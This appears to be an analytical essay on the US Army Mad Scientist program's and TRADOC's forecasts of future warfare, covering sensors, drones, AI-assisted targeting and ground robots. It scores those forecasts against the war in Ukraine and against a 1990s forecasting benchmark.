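The program responded to the invasion of Ukraine with posts that treated the war as evidence about the future, including *Russia-Ukraine Conflict: Sign Post to the Future* and *Insights from Ukraine on the Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Warfare*. The second title repeats the 2019 pamphlet's title almost word for word, so the staff evidently saw a connection between the war and their own assessment.

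That November, the program held a two-day conference at the National Museum of the United States Army on using history to forecast. By then the 2017 paper was five years old and the war was in its ninth month. The conference was an obvious occasion for the staff to start comparing the war with the paper's claims about sensors, cheap drones and the advantage of the defense.

The Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *Back to the Future* (2022) contains the agenda for a conference in four parts, on people, materiel, readiness, and doctrine and concepts. No session was on the program's past forecasts, and the words Ukraine, drones, robots and AI do not appear in any session title. Speakers compared the skills soldiers once needed with those they would need later, and past methods of design and production with future ones. A panel called "Echoes from the Past" included Sharon Weinberger, who had written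 a history of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The mental-performance director of the Cincinnati Reds baseball team spoke about training soldiers' brains. Jasper Jeffers, who had won the program's 2019 fiction contest as a colonel, returned as a brigadier general to discuss competition and readiness.

The agenda included no time for the staff to score their own forecasts, though speakers may well have mentioned Ukraine or an old prediction in passing. Scoring forecasts is different from studying how armies and technologies changed in the past. The staff would have had to list what they expected, decide what would count as a hit or a miss, and publish the misses.

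### The 2024 assessment

TRADOC replaced the 2019 pamphlet on August 1, 2024, with *The Operational Environment 2024-2034: Large-Scale Combat Operations*. The subtitle refers to major fighting between the armies of states, as opposed to the counterinsurgency of Iraq and Afghanistan. *New operational environment study focuses on large-scale combat operations* (Melling and Pettigrew, 2024), written by two members of the G-2 staff, presented it as a complete update. Unlike the 2021 revision, this one was a response to war. The staff's chief, Ian Sullivan, said the Army needed to learn from the wars then being fought in order to be ready.

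The staff set out 12 conditions of large-scale combat. Several concern an enemy's ability to block access to a region, use weapons of mass destruction and threaten the American homeland. Others concern the battlefield, where the Army should expect threats in every domain, sensors that leave little hidden, deadlier weapons, growing numbers of uncrewed systems, information operations and fighting in dense cities. According to Melling and Pettigrew, some of these conditions correspond to ideas already in FM 3-0, the Army's main operations manual. Agreement between the manual and the assessment therefore isn't independent confirmation of either.

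The assessment also has five implications for training, education and doctrine. One concerns the balance between maneuver, fires (artillery, missiles and other weapons that strike from a distance) and protection, because soldiers increasingly need to defend themselves against drones that watch and attack from overhead. Protection competes with the other two, since a unit that stops to hide gives up movement, and one that brings jammers and anti-drone guns has less room for other weapons. The G-2 had reasoned similarly in 2017, but the staff now tied the argument to drones, which were familiar and inexpensive. Another implication concerns the advantage of well-trained soldiers and leaders, which TRADOC had already stressed in 2021.

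AI is harder to place. Melling and Pettigrew do not mention it in their account of the conditions and implications. A short announcement leaves out a great deal, so it would be wrong to conclude that the staff had lost interest, but they did not choose AI as one of the points to put before the Army. The three assessments compare as follows:

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2050 | 2030 | 2034 |
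| Main subject | New technology and its effects on war | China, Russia and the pandemic | Large-scale combat |
| Reason for revising | Few new reasons beyond the 2017 text | The pandemic and rivals' modernization | Current conflicts |
| Uncrewed systems | Swarms a potential game changer by 2035, uncrewed systems a large part of forces by mid-century | Absent from the key judgments | One of the 12 conditions, with drone defense a growing concern |

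The shorter horizon removed the Era of Contested Equality and the mid-century forecasts that were hardest to check. The staff kept the emphasis on cities and still expected a battlefield where little stays hidden and attacks come in every domain. They moved uncrewed systems from a list of things that might change war to a list of conditions the Army should already prepare for.

The tone changed too. In 2019 the staff wrote about human progress and the technologies that might transform it. In 2024 TRADOC's commander, General Gary Brito, told soldiers to know their enemies as the Army had known the Soviets. That advice is more useful to trainers, who can build an enemy's equipment and habits into an exercise. However, a ten-year horizon is short for an Army that keeps its tanks for more than forty years.

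### AI in command, after the move to T2COM

In October 2025 the Army merged TRADOC and Futures Command into T2COM, which put work on the near and the distant future back under one command. The blog continued on a T2COM site. It had reached post 316 by March 2021, after a little over three years, at a rate of nearly two posts a week. It then slowed to about one a week, reaching post 595 in October 2026.

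The blog still covers a broad range of subjects. In September 2026 Dorsel "Flip" Boyer, an analyst on T2COM's intelligence staff, wrote about Russian sabotage in Europe. *Sabotage as a Service* (Boyer, 2026) describes the campaign as an old Soviet method that Russia has revived with digital tools. The editors introduced Boyer as a guest blogger, so the blog's guests are not always outsiders.

A week earlier, in *Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead* (2026), the retired colonel Stefan Banach had described a danger that directly affects autonomous weapons. Every connected machine has an identity, which includes its hardware signature and encryption keys. Banach warns that an adversary who takes over that identity can feed false data into an automated chain of decisions. The force then acts on the false data or stops trusting its machines. Participants in the Army Research Office's 2015 workshop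 had worried about much the same thing, but Banach specifies that the attacker can pose as a trusted machine without having to destroy it.

The wider argument is less convincing. Banach believes that the United States has been in a global "non-kinetic war" since the Second World War, and counts foreign purchases of land near defense sites among the attacks. This definition is so broad that it is hard to distinguish war from peace. Banach's remedies include an international convention on such warfare and training centers devoted to it.

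James Giordano and Elise Annett addressed AI in command more directly that October in *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026). They began with the war in Ukraine, where weapons that navigate, identify targets and attack were coming to depend less on human oversight. They used American strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop", in which a fighter tries to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the enemy. AI now contributes to all four steps. It monitors through always-on sensors, combines their data, predicts what may happen and guides machines that act on the result.

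Giordano and Annett call the consequence "cognitive compression," in which the interval between sensing and acting shrinks until a person has little chance to intervene meaningfully. They also argue that the Army should treat drones as nodes in a network that communicates and adapts as a group, rather than as separate aircraft. On that view, shooting down one drone may matter little if the others can take over its work.

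Giordano and Annett's proposal, "Synthesized Command and Control", would extend the Army's practice of mission command from junior officers to mixed groups of people and AI systems. In mission command, a commander states an intent and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Humans would still set the intent and be morally accountable.

Their own account of speed makes that last condition difficult to meet. A lieutenant who sees civilians at the target can recognize that the order no longer fits and hold fire. If a machine acts before anyone can intervene, the commander can only set its limits beforehand. The Army can hold the commander responsible for those limits, but setting them gives the commander less control than approving each attack. The need to rely on preset limits also varies. Giordano and Annett apply their warning about fractions of a second to highly contested environments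 in general, whereas the G-2 had expected defenders to feel the pressure most.

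## How the early forecasts compare with the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first long war between two large, modern armies since the program's relaunch. The fighting was still going on in late 2026, so there is plenty of evidence to compare with what the program and the G-2 had expected. Neither the Army nor anyone else appears to have published such a comparison. The closest work is much broader. In *The Futures of War*, Osinga (2024) sorted three decades of Western thinking before the invasion into five perspectives. The verdicts in the table below are therefore editorial judgments, and a reasonable reader could rate several of the forecasts one step higher or lower.

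TRADOC wrote that particular things "will" happen by 2035 or by mid-century. Those statements are worth scoring because an officer who bought equipment based on them would turn out to be right or wrong. In the foreword to the 2019 pamphlet, however, TRADOC promised only a description, and a description of what might happen can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. Other statements are too loose to score, such as the count of countries developing military robots.

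A claim counts as borne out if its hit condition was normal along the front by late 2026, and as partly borne out if the condition held only in some places or respects. It counts as not borne out if its date passed without a hit, or if the fighting was a fair test of the claim and showed it to be wrong. The remaining claims are not yet due. A claim that came true early counts as a hit, because most of the deadlines took the form "by mid-century".

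| Claim | Origin and horizon | What would count as a hit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap sensors make it hard to stay hidden | Official pamphlet, 2019, by mid-century | Drones usually find troops who move near the front | Borne out, early |
| Armies must spread out | Staff assessment, 2017, to 2050 | Both sides hold ground with small, scattered groups | Borne out |
| The defense gains on land | Staff assessment, 2017, to 2050 | Attackers pay heavily for small gains, year after year | Borne out |
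| Crossing open ground becomes deadly | Staff assessment, 2017, to 2050 | Vehicles come under attack many kilometers behind the front | Borne out |
| Jamming cuts communications | Staff assessment, 2017, to 2050 | Units and weapons regularly lose their links | Borne out |
| Engagements are fast and wars long | Official pamphlet, 2019, 2035 to 2050 | Fights outrun human reactions, yet the war lasts for years | Partly borne out |
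| Cities become the normal battlefield | Staff assessment, 2017, to 2050 | Most fighting takes place in dense built-up areas | Partly borne out |
| Machines find targets and people only supervise | Staff assessment, 2017, to 2050 | Most attacks go ahead without a person approving each one | Partly borne out |
| Robots carry loads on US foot patrols | Army strategy, 2017, by 2025 | Infantry units patrol with them as a matter of course | Partly borne out |
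| Sensors may end operational surprise | Official pamphlet, 2019, by mid-century | Large attacks no longer catch the enemy unprepared | Not borne out so far |
| Hardened GPS shells defeat jamming | Official pamphlet, 2019, by 2035 | Such shells stay accurate under heavy jamming | Not borne out so far |
| Drones fight in autonomous swarms | Official pamphlet, 2019, by 2035 | Large groups coordinate themselves in ordinary operations | Not yet due |
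| Robots replace infantry | Conference speakers, 2017, no firm date | Robots take and hold ground alone | Not yet due |
| Soldiers fight in exoskeletons | Army strategy, 2017, no firm date | Combat units wear them in action | Not yet due |
| Lasers and railguns give a decisive edge | Official pamphlet, 2019, by 2050 | One side wins battles because it has them | Not yet due |

The claims about sensors, dispersal, defense and open ground are parts of a single argument, so four correct forecasts among them count for less than four independent ones. Claims without a date also have an unfair advantage, because they can't be wrong about timing.

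### Hiding, moving and attacking

The first-person-view (FPV) drone did more than any other weapon to make movement deadly. A pilot steers this small aircraft through its camera and usually crashes it into the target. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, said in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Ukraine's defense ministry bought about 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Both sets of figures come from a warring party that wanted foreign money for drones, and the planned drones may not all have been delivered.

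Soldiers and reporters in 2025 commonly described a belt 10 to 20 kilometers deep in which drones hunted vehicles and even individuals. Troops often walked the last stretch to their positions in twos and threes, because a truck would draw an attack. Outside analysts at RAND drew the same lesson about dispersal in a May 2025 report, commissioned by the US air forces in Europe and Africa, whose title begins "Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable". *War without victory* (Taran, 2025) discusses the report. Taran runs a Ukrainian school for drone operators, and so knows the subject but has a side in the war.

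The war's small territorial changes show the advantage of the defense. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025 and, by Ukraine's count, lost more than 400,000 soldiers killed and wounded. Even if the true number was half that, such heavy losses for so little ground look much like the G-2's "no man's land". Sensors and drones were only part of the reason, because minefields, artillery and shortages of trained troops also slowed attackers.

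The staff went too far in suggesting that sensors might end surprise. Ukraine surprised Russia with its offensive in the Kharkiv region in September 2022, and again when it crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, when drones were already widespread. Commanders can see vehicles without knowing what they are for. The Australian Army Research Centre says the pace of operations and both sides' deception still hide much of this war from outside observers, and some aspects may stay hidden for decades. This is also a reason to treat the verdicts on the forecasts as tentative.

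The forecast of fast fights in a long war was half right. The war has lasted more than four and a half years, but only individual strikes were fast. The battle for the small city of Bakhmut took most of a year, and people had plenty of time to make decisions. TRADOC also hedged about the length of campaigns, which makes the forecast hard to score. It wrote that campaigns "could be protracted", and a few pages later that forces "may only be able to wage short duration campaigns" before they had to replace people and equipment. Russia and Ukraine have both replaced people and equipment and continued fighting.

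The G-2's forecast that defenders would choose cities for cover is harder to judge. Mariupol and Bakhmut were among the war's worst battles, yet the failed Ukrainian offensive of 2023 took place largely across fields and tree lines. In a collection on the war, the Modern War Institute (2025), a research center at West Point, presented it as an open debate whether urban warfare is an "inevitable challenge or avoidable distraction". The G-2 gave less thought to how well a trench in a tree line works when the attacker has to cross a kilometer of open field to reach it.

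### Jamming and machines that finish the attack

The staff correctly predicted that armies would lose their communications links. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several reasons. TRADOC also forecast, in its list of potential game changers to 2035, that GPS-guided munitions hardened against interference would defeat jamming. But Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024 put the hit rate of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, below 10 percent after Russian jamming improved. The forecast may still prove correct by 2035 if receivers improve.

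Both armies looked for ways to do without the radio link. From 2024 Russian units, and soon Ukrainian ones, flew drones that unreel a thin optical fiber behind them, which jammers cannot disrupt. Another way is to let the drone complete the attack alone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes how this works in the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by a company called The Fourth Law and used by dozens of Ukrainian units. A pilot flies it towards the target, selects the target on a screen and waits for a red flash that confirms the lock. A small onboard computer then flies the last 500 meters, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

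NPR's reporter watched a drone without explosives chase an old car down a dirt road after the pilot had let go of the controls. This shows that the guidance works on one car in a field near Kyiv, but not how often it works against a camouflaged vehicle in smoke. The founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but this is a sales claim that no measurement supports.

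This doesn't fit neatly into the G-2's scheme of people in, on or out of the loop. The pilot approves the attack, so a person is in the loop at the start. At 100 kilometers an hour, a plausible speed for such a drone, the last 500 meters take 18 seconds. The pilot may have time to call the attack off if the radio still works, but nobody can if the enemy is jamming it. So whether the drone is supervised after the pilot approves the attack can depend on the enemy's jammers.

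The G-2 had expected speed to reduce the human role, but in Ukraine jamming did more to reduce it. A member of the company's test team told NPR that AI drones are useful because they are hard to jam, and insisted that humans select the targets. But Azhnyuk said the same kind of software can choose a target by itself. Another Ukrainian maker, Saker, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already attacked on a small scale without human oversight. No outsider has confirmed how often this happens, and manufacturers have reasons both to exaggerate and to keep quiet about it.

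Munitions that seek out their own targets arrived earlier than TRADOC forecast. It had placed them in the Era of Contested Equality, after 2035. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. By contrast, *Obstructive Warfare*, a sceptical paper from 2024, forecasts that AI's effect on war will fall short of what futurists expect. It also disputes the idea that whoever masters the chain from sensor to weapon will dominate. The war has so far supported the paper on that point, since Russia and Ukraine both use AI-guided drones and neither dominates.

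### Robots on the ground

Swarms have been slower to appear than individual smart drones. In 2025 a Ukrainian company, Swarmer, and its military users described attacks in which a few drones, typically three, divided the work among themselves. These groups were much smaller and less autonomous than the massed, self-organizing swarms that TRADOC had in mind. Most drones still had their own pilot. With millions of cheap aircraft and enough pilots, Ukraine could get much of the effect of a swarm without the software, which may be why the software was not more urgent.

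Each year the war in Ukraine produces more evidence for the view of the Georgetown speakers who expected machines to displace the infantry. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said its robots and drones had taken prisoners without any infantry present. By October 2026 The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) had described a whole operation, called Vivaldi, in which uncrewed ground vehicles got through Russian lines in the Donbas and disrupted the defenses. It credited the operation with recovering dozens of square miles. One of its two writers had fought alongside Ukrainian forces.

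If that account holds up, it is the best evidence yet against the G-2's view that attackers will stay at a disadvantage. A robot can cross open ground that would kill a platoon, and the attacker can accept losing it. But in Vivaldi, infantry still had to follow after the robots cleared the way. The dramatic machines discussed in 2017 have contributed little. Air Force Times' *Future infantry might not need humans* (2017) described a Russian video, shown at the conference, of uncrewed tanks roaming a city, destroying other tanks and killing snipers. When Russia tried its Uran-9 robot tank in Syria, the operators had trouble keeping contact with it.

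The American forecast with the nearest date was for load-carrying robots on foot patrols by 2025. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* lists one such machine, the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, as an established program for infantry brigades, and units have since fitted it with autonomy kits for other jobs. According to Defense News' *From drone swarms to exoskeletons, Army charts path for robotic future* (2024), the Army had met its early goals, including lighter loads for soldiers on foot. Yet in a large exercise in August 2024, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division was moving gear and simulated casualties with a motor-assisted wheelbarrow, which can carry up to 500 pounds but needs a soldier to walk behind it.

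Exoskeletons have had a similar fate. In 2013 US Special Operations Command proposed a full armored "Iron Man" suit, but the Pentagon later settled for developing parts of it. Defense News reported that the result was simpler attachments that take some strain off the hips, back and legs. Lasers are further along. The Army sent laser-armed vehicles to the Middle East for trials in 2024, and Ukraine has announced a laser of its own, but neither has decided a battle. The US Navy stopped funding its railgun in 2021.

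### How much was foresight?

Several of the correct forecasts describe features of a war that had already started. In July 2014, after drones had flown overhead, Russian rockets struck a Ukrainian force near Zelenopillia, in eastern Ukraine, and killed about 30 soldiers within minutes. American officers closely studied the strike and Russia's jamming in the same campaign. In 2017 Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, TRADOC's deputy commander, told the Georgetown audience about Russia's combination of cyberattacks and troops in Ukraine. A writer who knew all this could expect sensors, jamming and quick artillery fire in a later war with Russia without great foresight.

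The conclusion about defense and long wars is more impressive, because it ran against what many senior people believed. The G-2's assessment, published by Small Wars Journal, opens with General Milley's challenge to the Army to rethink its assumptions about future war. In February 2022 Milley, by then the top US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Anyone who had taken the assessment seriously should have given more weight to the possibility of a long war. But the assessment could not have settled the question, because it was about wars between equals and few people thought Ukraine was Russia's equal.

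TRADOC's staff correctly forecast the economics of cheap drones but got the details wrong. They wrote of a "cost curve competition" in which large numbers of inexpensive systems could beat costlier ones, but they placed this in mid-century and linked it to AI and self-organizing swarms. The 2019 pamphlet doesn't mention hobby-style drones built by the million and each flown by a human pilot. It doesn't mention optical fiber either, although the US Army had worked on a fiber-guided missile in the 1980s. This mistake may have mattered more than the others, because a planner waiting for swarm software would not have ordered FPV drones in 2019.

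TRADOC foresaw how quickly armies would have to change. It wrote that by mid-century they would adapt "between and during engagements" as well as between wars. By 2023, engineers and soldiers in Ukraine were changing radio frequencies and software within weeks, more than a decade before the Era of Contested Equality was due to begin.

### A yardstick from the 1990s

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) provides a benchmark for this record by assessing forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. Kott is the Army Research Laboratory scientist behind the report on the battlefield of 2050, and Perconti was the laboratory's director. Their sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army study project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements about ground warfare technology and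 asked ten senior Army scientists to score each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit.

The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure). Sensing forecasts scored highest, at 0.95, and forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. The table on Ukraine shows a similar pattern, with sensors and jamming near the top and exoskeletons and railguns near the bottom.

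However, a score of 0.76 was easier to reach than it sounds. A statement counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, sold one or used one experimentally. By that rule, lasers would already count as a correct forecast in the Ukraine table, and exoskeletons might too. Kott and Perconti also dropped the forecasters' qualifications, changing "possible if research succeeds" to "will". They left out forecasts about how armies would fight, which are the G-2's best ones. On their list, one forecaster predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020 and another predicted none on any ground or air platform, so one of the two was bound to do well.

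They acknowledged a deeper problem, which is that they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them. The Ukraine table has the same gap, since it has no row for the FPV drone, which the program did not forecast. Some of the older forecasters came closer to forecasting it. They predicted that swarms of armed drones would destroy ground targets by 2020, and that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones to look several hundred yards ahead.

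A stricter rule would give a very different result. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti cite, S. R. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. Only 14 percent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead passed. A claim made in 2019 about 2050 has a 31-year horizon, so the event would have to occur between about 2041 and 2059. If mid-century is read as a predicted date rather than a deadline, the 2019 forecast of a transparent battlefield fails because it came true too early. Such an error matters to an army because the enemy has the weapon before the army has budgeted for it.

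### Whether the Army prepared

The Army planned its robots around older problems. A 2016 draft of the U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy* put situational awareness and lighter loads for soldiers first, then automated convoys, and left uncrewed combat vehicles for the long term. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had frequently attacked convoys. By 2021, soldiers had tested columns of one crewed truck followed by nine robotic ones over 2,000 uncrewed miles. Defense News reported that money was not the main obstacle, as funding for the robot strategy rose from $7 million in fiscal 2015 to $335 million in 2021, and the request for 2025 was $480 million.

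In September 2024, two and a half years into the war, the Army still listed an FPV drone as a new project. Stuart Hatfield, the official who presented the list, did not expect the Army's update of the strategy to change its priorities. TRADOC had published its warning about small, cheap, disposable systems five years earlier, and it is hard to find a purchase that resulted from it.

The large orders came only after Ukraine had shown what the drones could do. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every squad have cheap, expendable drones by the end of fiscal 2026. That November the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Reuters that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and aimed to buy at least a million within two to three years. That target is smaller than the number of FPV drones Ukraine said it bought in 2024 alone.
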